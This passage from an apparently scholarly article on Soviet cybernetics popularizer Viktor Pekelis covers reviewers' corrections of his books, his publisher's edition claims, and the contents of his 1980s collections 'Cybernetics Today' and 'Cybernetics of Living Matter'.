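Berger also listed several small errors. Pekelis had used the firefly's glow as an example of an unsolved puzzle, although chemists had already explained much of it. He had misdescribed a self-regulating system for growing the green alga *Chlorella*, which depends on constant stirring because the cells tend to sink. He had also concluded from the electrical signals of plants that they have a "nervous system", whereas Berger attributed the voltages to differences in how plants process electrically charged substances. The translator may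 have introduced another mistake, a confusion of quadrillions with thousands of *biliony* (trillions). A Russian quadrillion is a thousand Czech *biliony*, while the Czech *kvadrilion* is a billion times larger.

Three of Berger's corrections concern biology, and apart from ALGOL he found nothing wrong with what Pekelis wrote about computers. Perhaps Pekelis, like many popular writers on cybernetics, was less reliable when he applied its comparisons to living things. The praise in both reviews should be discounted somewhat, because Czech reviewers had good reason to be polite about Soviet books in the years after the Soviet invasion of 1968. The faults they pointed out are better evidence that they had read the books closely.

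### The publisher's claims

In its 1987 author's note, which The Mitr reproduces, Mir claimed that *Cybernetics A to Z* and *Cybernetic Medley* had gone through over thirty editions between them "within a few years", in the Soviet Union and abroad. The table above lists ten, the last of which came out after the note. The real total must be higher because the table's source catalogues cover few countries and could easily miss Russian reprints or translations into the languages of the Soviet republics. Mir's figure may therefore be right, but "within a few years" is more doubtful, since the nine editions up to 1987 span about seventeen years.

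Of the more than thirty books and collections that Mir credited to Pekelis, only seven are identifiable, even with the unconfirmed *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*:

- *Bystree mysli*
- *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*
- the 1968 collection by Berg and colleagues
- the Little Encyclopedia
- *Cybernetic Medley*
- Makarov's *Cybernetics Today*, to which Pekelis contributed three articles as well as the compiler's note
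- *Realize Your Potential!*, his book on human abilities

"Over thirty" appears twice in the note, once for the editions of two books and once for everything Pekelis wrote. The publisher may have counted translations as separate books, or repeated one number by mistake.

The prizes are harder to check because Mir did not give the years, the contests or the winning books, so the claim rests on the publisher's word. Pekelis's reputation has a little more support. In 1974, thirteen years before Mir's note, Berger wrote that the Soviet press knew him as an outstanding popularizer of cybernetics. *Bystree mysli* dates from 1959, so he was plausibly also among the first Soviet popular writers on the subject.

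### Pekelis and two contemporaries

Yelena Saparina's *Cybernetics Within Us* (1966) appeared in English, translated by Vladimir Talmy, eight years before Pekelis's *Cybernetics A to Z*. Saparina wrote for people with no previous knowledge of cybernetics, biology or electronics. While Pekelis covered the whole of cybernetics, she kept to living systems and described the body as a vast set of self-regulating devices that hold blood pressure steady, adjust the gastric juices and keep the heart in rhythm. Like Pekelis, she was fond of odd questions, such as whether a rat can tell a Raphael Madonna from a Picasso. In his 1974 preface, Pekelis named four writers of popular books in English on cybernetics, but not Saparina.

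*Tekhnicheskaya kibernetika* (1958), by the Leningrad cyberneticist Leonid Kraizmer, came out in Russian a year before *Bystree mysli*. The US Air Force translated it into English with its own computer, and editors corrected the output. The 95-page translation appeared in 1967 as *Technical Cybernetics*, with the author's name misspelled "Kraytmer". The American military also had Pekelis's 1968 collection translated, but ordinary publishers issued his popular books abroad, including one in Slovakia that specialised in children's books.

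## Later writing on human abilities and the future of computers

In 1984 Znanie published the fourth edition of Pekelis's *Tvoi vozmozhnosti, chelovek!* ("Your Possibilities, Man!"), a book about people rather than machines. The Japanese union catalogue CiNii lists it as a revised and enlarged edition in the "Znanie Library" series. The dates of the first three editions are unconfirmed.

Mir's *Realize Your Potential!* (1987), which Anatoli Rosenzweig translated from Russian, is probably the English version. The titles have similar meanings and the translation came out three years after the fourth edition, but Mir's description does not name the Russian original.

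### Unused reserves

*Realize Your Potential!*, which Mir subtitled *Discover Your Hidden Powers*, argues that people have reserves of intellectual, psychological and physical strength, and that there are ways to draw on them. In the West it would have counted as self-help. According to the publisher's summary, which The Mitr reproduces, the book deals with improving observation, memory and concentration, and touches on how to organise oneself and how people get on in groups. Mir expected many readers to find sections that applied to them personally.

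The thesis that people have unused reserves of ability is easy to accept in a modest form, since most people can learn to memorise a speech or keep to a timetable. Stronger versions, such as the popular belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, are false. Mir's summary gives no figure for the reserves, so it is unclear how strong a version Pekelis held.

The summary does not mention cybernetics either. The accompanying author's note calls cybernetics the key theme of "several" of Pekelis's books but does not include this one, so there is no evidence that he linked the two himself.

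He could easily have done so, because his colleague Berg had described cybernetics as a way of making people more effective. Berg's April 1959 report to the leadership of the Academy of Sciences appears in full in Zakharov, Podlovchenko and Fet's *Istoriya informatiki v Rossii* (2003) ("History of Informatics in Russia"). Berg said that the task of cybernetics was to make human activity more effective wherever people had to control something. He insisted that automation did not exclude people, with their knowledge, abilities and imagination. His example of bad control was the Soviet economy, where managers relied on late and incomplete information from a large staff that still calculated on wooden abacuses. Even good managers, he said, had to decide largely by guesswork or habit. Berg's remedy was electronic equipment, whereas a book on observation and memory is meant to improve the person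 who makes the decisions.

### Cybernetics Today

In 1984 Mir published *Cybernetics Today: Achievements, Challenges, Prospects*, compiled by Pekelis and translated by Felix and Valerian Palkin. Igor Makarov edited the collection and wrote its chapter on industrial robots. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, like Berg a senior member of the Academy, wrote the preface. Berg, who had written the preface to the Little Encyclopedia, had died in 1979 after twenty years as chairman of the Council on Cybernetics. The catalogue record for the new collection lists an index, which Přadka had wanted in the Little Encyclopedia.

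The collection opens with Kolmogorov's "Automata and Life", which had also opened the first chapter of the 1968 book. It omits Kolman's reply, perhaps because he had broken with the Soviet Communist Party and moved to Sweden in 1976.

By 1984 the contributors were arguing about "artificial intelligence" more than "thinking machines", but they still disagreed about whether it was possible. In a part called "Artificial Intelligence: Pros and Cons", the former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik contributes a one-page piece titled "Why Artificial Intelligence?" The psychologist Andrei Brushlinsky follows a few pages later with "Why Artificial Intelligence Is Impossible". V. S. Tyukhtin then compares the capabilities of natural and artificial intelligence, and B. V. Biryukov discusses those of artificial intelligence. The exchange takes up 28 pages.

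The part on the arts is more than twice as long, at 71 pages. R. Kh. Zaripov wrote about modelling music, which Kolmogorov had thought premature. The mathematician Elena Ventsel, who published fiction as I. Grekova, discussed the controversy over "machine creativeness". Pekelis had given machine-made art several chapters of *Cybernetic Medley*, so the emphasis may reflect his own taste.

Much of Makarov's collection is about practical work, including computer networks, economic planning and the "information handling industry". The career of one contributor, Modest Gaaze-Rapoport, shows how the field had changed since the 1960s. His colleague Dmitry Pospelov, who also wrote for the collection, recalled in Zakharov and colleagues' volume that Gaaze-Rapoport worked on bionics in the 1960s, when people had great hopes for it. In 1966 he moved to an institute that designed automated management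 systems for industry. He later worked on artificial intelligence, including programs that generated fairy tales. His chapter in *Cybernetics Today* is titled "Where Is Cybernetics Heading?"

### Pekelis's essays on the future

Pekelis wrote roughly 52 of the book's 367 pages, an unusually large share for a compiler. His introductory note takes up ten of them, and his three essays take up the other 42.

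"Social Applications of Cybernetics" is fifteen pages long and follows two chapters on how people and computers should divide their work. One of those chapters, by the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov and Yu. M. Kanygin, is about the limits of computer use.

"The Formula of a Collective Genius" is the longest of the three, at nineteen pages, and opens the final part, "Foreseeing the Future". The title suggests an intelligence that belongs to a group, which would fit the argument in the 1968 foreword that intelligence has no meaning outside society. The group could be people, machines or both.

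"Cybernetics and the Computer: Some Predictions" closes the book and is only eight pages long. The table of contents does not show what Pekelis predicted, by what date, or what role he expected people to keep.

Two of the chapters between Pekelis's last two essays propose ways of building an artificial brain, one of them optical. Another, by the science-fiction writer Igor Rosokhovatsky and A. A. Stogny, is about a "cybernetic double", and the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky contributed 22 pages on extraterrestrial civilisations and artificial intelligence. Pekelis therefore put his predictions after some of the most speculative material in the book, much as the 1968 collection had kept its speculation for the last chapter.

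### The Russian series

*Cybernetics Today* is a translation, but its catalogue record and contents list do not identify the Russian volumes it was translated from. Those volumes probably belonged to a Nauka series called "Cybernetics: Unlimited Possibilities and Possible Limitations". Makarov's *Kibernetika zhivogo* ("Cybernetics of the Living", 1984) came out in that series, and Pekelis compiled its English version.

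The series continued after the collapse of the Soviet Union. It includes a 2003 book by Zakharov and colleagues. Its copyright page gives 1963 as the series' founding year and still lists Makarov as series editor, but "Informatics" had replaced "Cybernetics" in the series title. *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*, the early collection linked to Pekelis, dates from about 1963 and has a title very similar to that of the series, so it may have been the first volume. If so, Pekelis worked on the series, on and off, for about twenty years.

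### Cybernetics of Living Matter

The English version of *Kibernetika zhivogo* combined Pekelis's two interests. Mir published it in 1987 as *Cybernetics of Living Matter: Nature, Man, Information*, translated by Vitaly Kisin. Mir Titles' *Cybernetics Of Living Matter* (2018) reproduces the contents, but its heading misspells the editor's name as "Markov".

The Russian book has 140 pages and the subtitle "Biology and Information". The translation, Makarov's *Cybernetics of living matter* (1987), has 364 pages according to its catalogue record, and "Biology and Information" is the first of its three parts. Smaller pages may account for some of the difference, but Mir probably also added material from elsewhere.

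Some of the texts were old by then. Lyapunov, who wrote a chapter on the cybernetic approach to theoretical biology, had died in 1973. Timofeev-Ressovsky, the geneticist who had joked about "a complete cybernetics", wrote on genetics and evolution.

The second and third parts cover many of the subjects of *Realize Your Potential!* from the scientists' point of view. The physiologist Pyotr Anokhin compared natural and artificial intelligence, and A. B. Kogan examined what makes the brain reliable. Other chapters are about daily rhythms, sleep, the subconscious, and the human operator's role in engineering systems. These parts include some of the research behind advice on memory and concentration, in a more technical form.

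Pekelis wrote a thirteen-page introductory note and, as in *Cybernetics Today*, the final essay. This was the nine-page "Overhaul of Man", which follows chapters on old age and on experiments to extend life. In its blurb, Mir also promised a discussion of death and immortality. Engineers overhaul machines, so the essay is probably about repairing or renewing the body. The word also plays on the comparison between people and machines that Pekelis, Berg and Kolman had been careful to limit in 1968.

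### The last Soviet editions

Most of Pekelis's dated publications after 1984 are translations: *Realize Your Potential!*, *Cybernetics of Living Matter*, and the English and Latvian versions of *Cybernetic Medley*. The Latvian version appeared in a series called Apvārsnis ("Horizon"). Each translation probably came from an older Russian book.

Goodreads lists a 1991 Russian edition of *Kiberneticheskaya smes*, the latest dated edition of any of Pekelis's books.
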